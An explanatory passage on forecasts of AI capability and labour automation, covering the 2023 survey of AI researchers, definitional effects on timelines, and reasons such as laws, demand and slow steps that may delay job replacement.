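In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues report that these dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the 2022 survey.

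Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than they expected machines to outperform people at every task. The two estimates should have been close together, because occupations are made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation of labour also requires firms to adopt the machines, but slow adoption should not explain the gap, because the survey asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The gap suggests that people imagine something much harder when they think about a whole job than when they think about a list of tasks. Even for a single milestone, changing how the question was asked moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

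The survey is now mostly useful as a record of opinion. Respondents answered before reasoning models existed and long before AI began to solve famous open problems. The researchers moved one forecast by 48 years within a year, so they probably did not base it on a detailed model.

The definition matters just as much for short forecasts, which Cotra says it can double or triple. She had defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace of progress, a threshold she calls arbitrary. In April 2026, she thought AI working alone would get stuck within weeks. She expected it to be able to make at least some progress alone within a couple of years, and expected that a couple of years after that, losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the people. Her forecast for when AI could do AI research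 was therefore about two years or about four, depending on the definition.

### Why people may keep their jobs after AI can do them

Software engineering shows that AI can do many of a worker's tasks without replacing the worker. Narayanan recalls that a year ago many people expected software output to explode, and engineers to become obsolete, once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Poor code quality, long-term maintenance problems and burnout have offset some of the benefit.

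His explanation is that companies can hand over any work they understand well enough to specify, which leaves people with the work between those tasks. For example, an engineer still has to find out what a customer actually needs, or notice that two teams are solving the same problem. Narayanan expects this to remain a bottleneck in most office jobs even when AI does all the specifiable tasks. TED-AI would by definition do this remaining work too. His argument is therefore a good reason not to conclude from AI's success on separate tasks that it is close to TED-AI, but a weaker reason to expect companies to keep people once TED-AI exists.

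Even TED-AI would face other delays in replacing workers, because of laws and customers' preferences. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign prescriptions, software that diagnoses better than doctors can't take over that task until legislators change the law. Customers may also prefer a person. Audiences still pay to watch people play chess, for example, although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

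Lower prices can increase the demand for whatever people still do. Suppose AI takes over 90% of an accountant's work on each set of accounts, and the price falls so far that customers want five times as many. Accountants then have half as much work as before. If customers wanted ten times as many, they would have as much work as before.

Slow steps can also limit how much AI speeds up a whole project. In a hypothetical drug project, laboratory and desk work take four years and clinical trials take six. If AI reduced the laboratory and desk work to no time at all, the project would still take six years, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. Companies could run more trials at once, but they would need more patients, nurses and hospital beds.

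The longer employers take to adopt AI, the less the pace of algorithmic research affects when people lose their jobs to it. Suppose AI will be able to do an occupation's work four years from now, and employers take another 15 years to adopt it. If faster research halves the first period, replacement comes after 17 years instead of 19. More capable AI could shorten the second period too, for example by rebuilding an insurer's records or rewriting its software in days, but the insurer would still have to wait for the regulator to approve the change.
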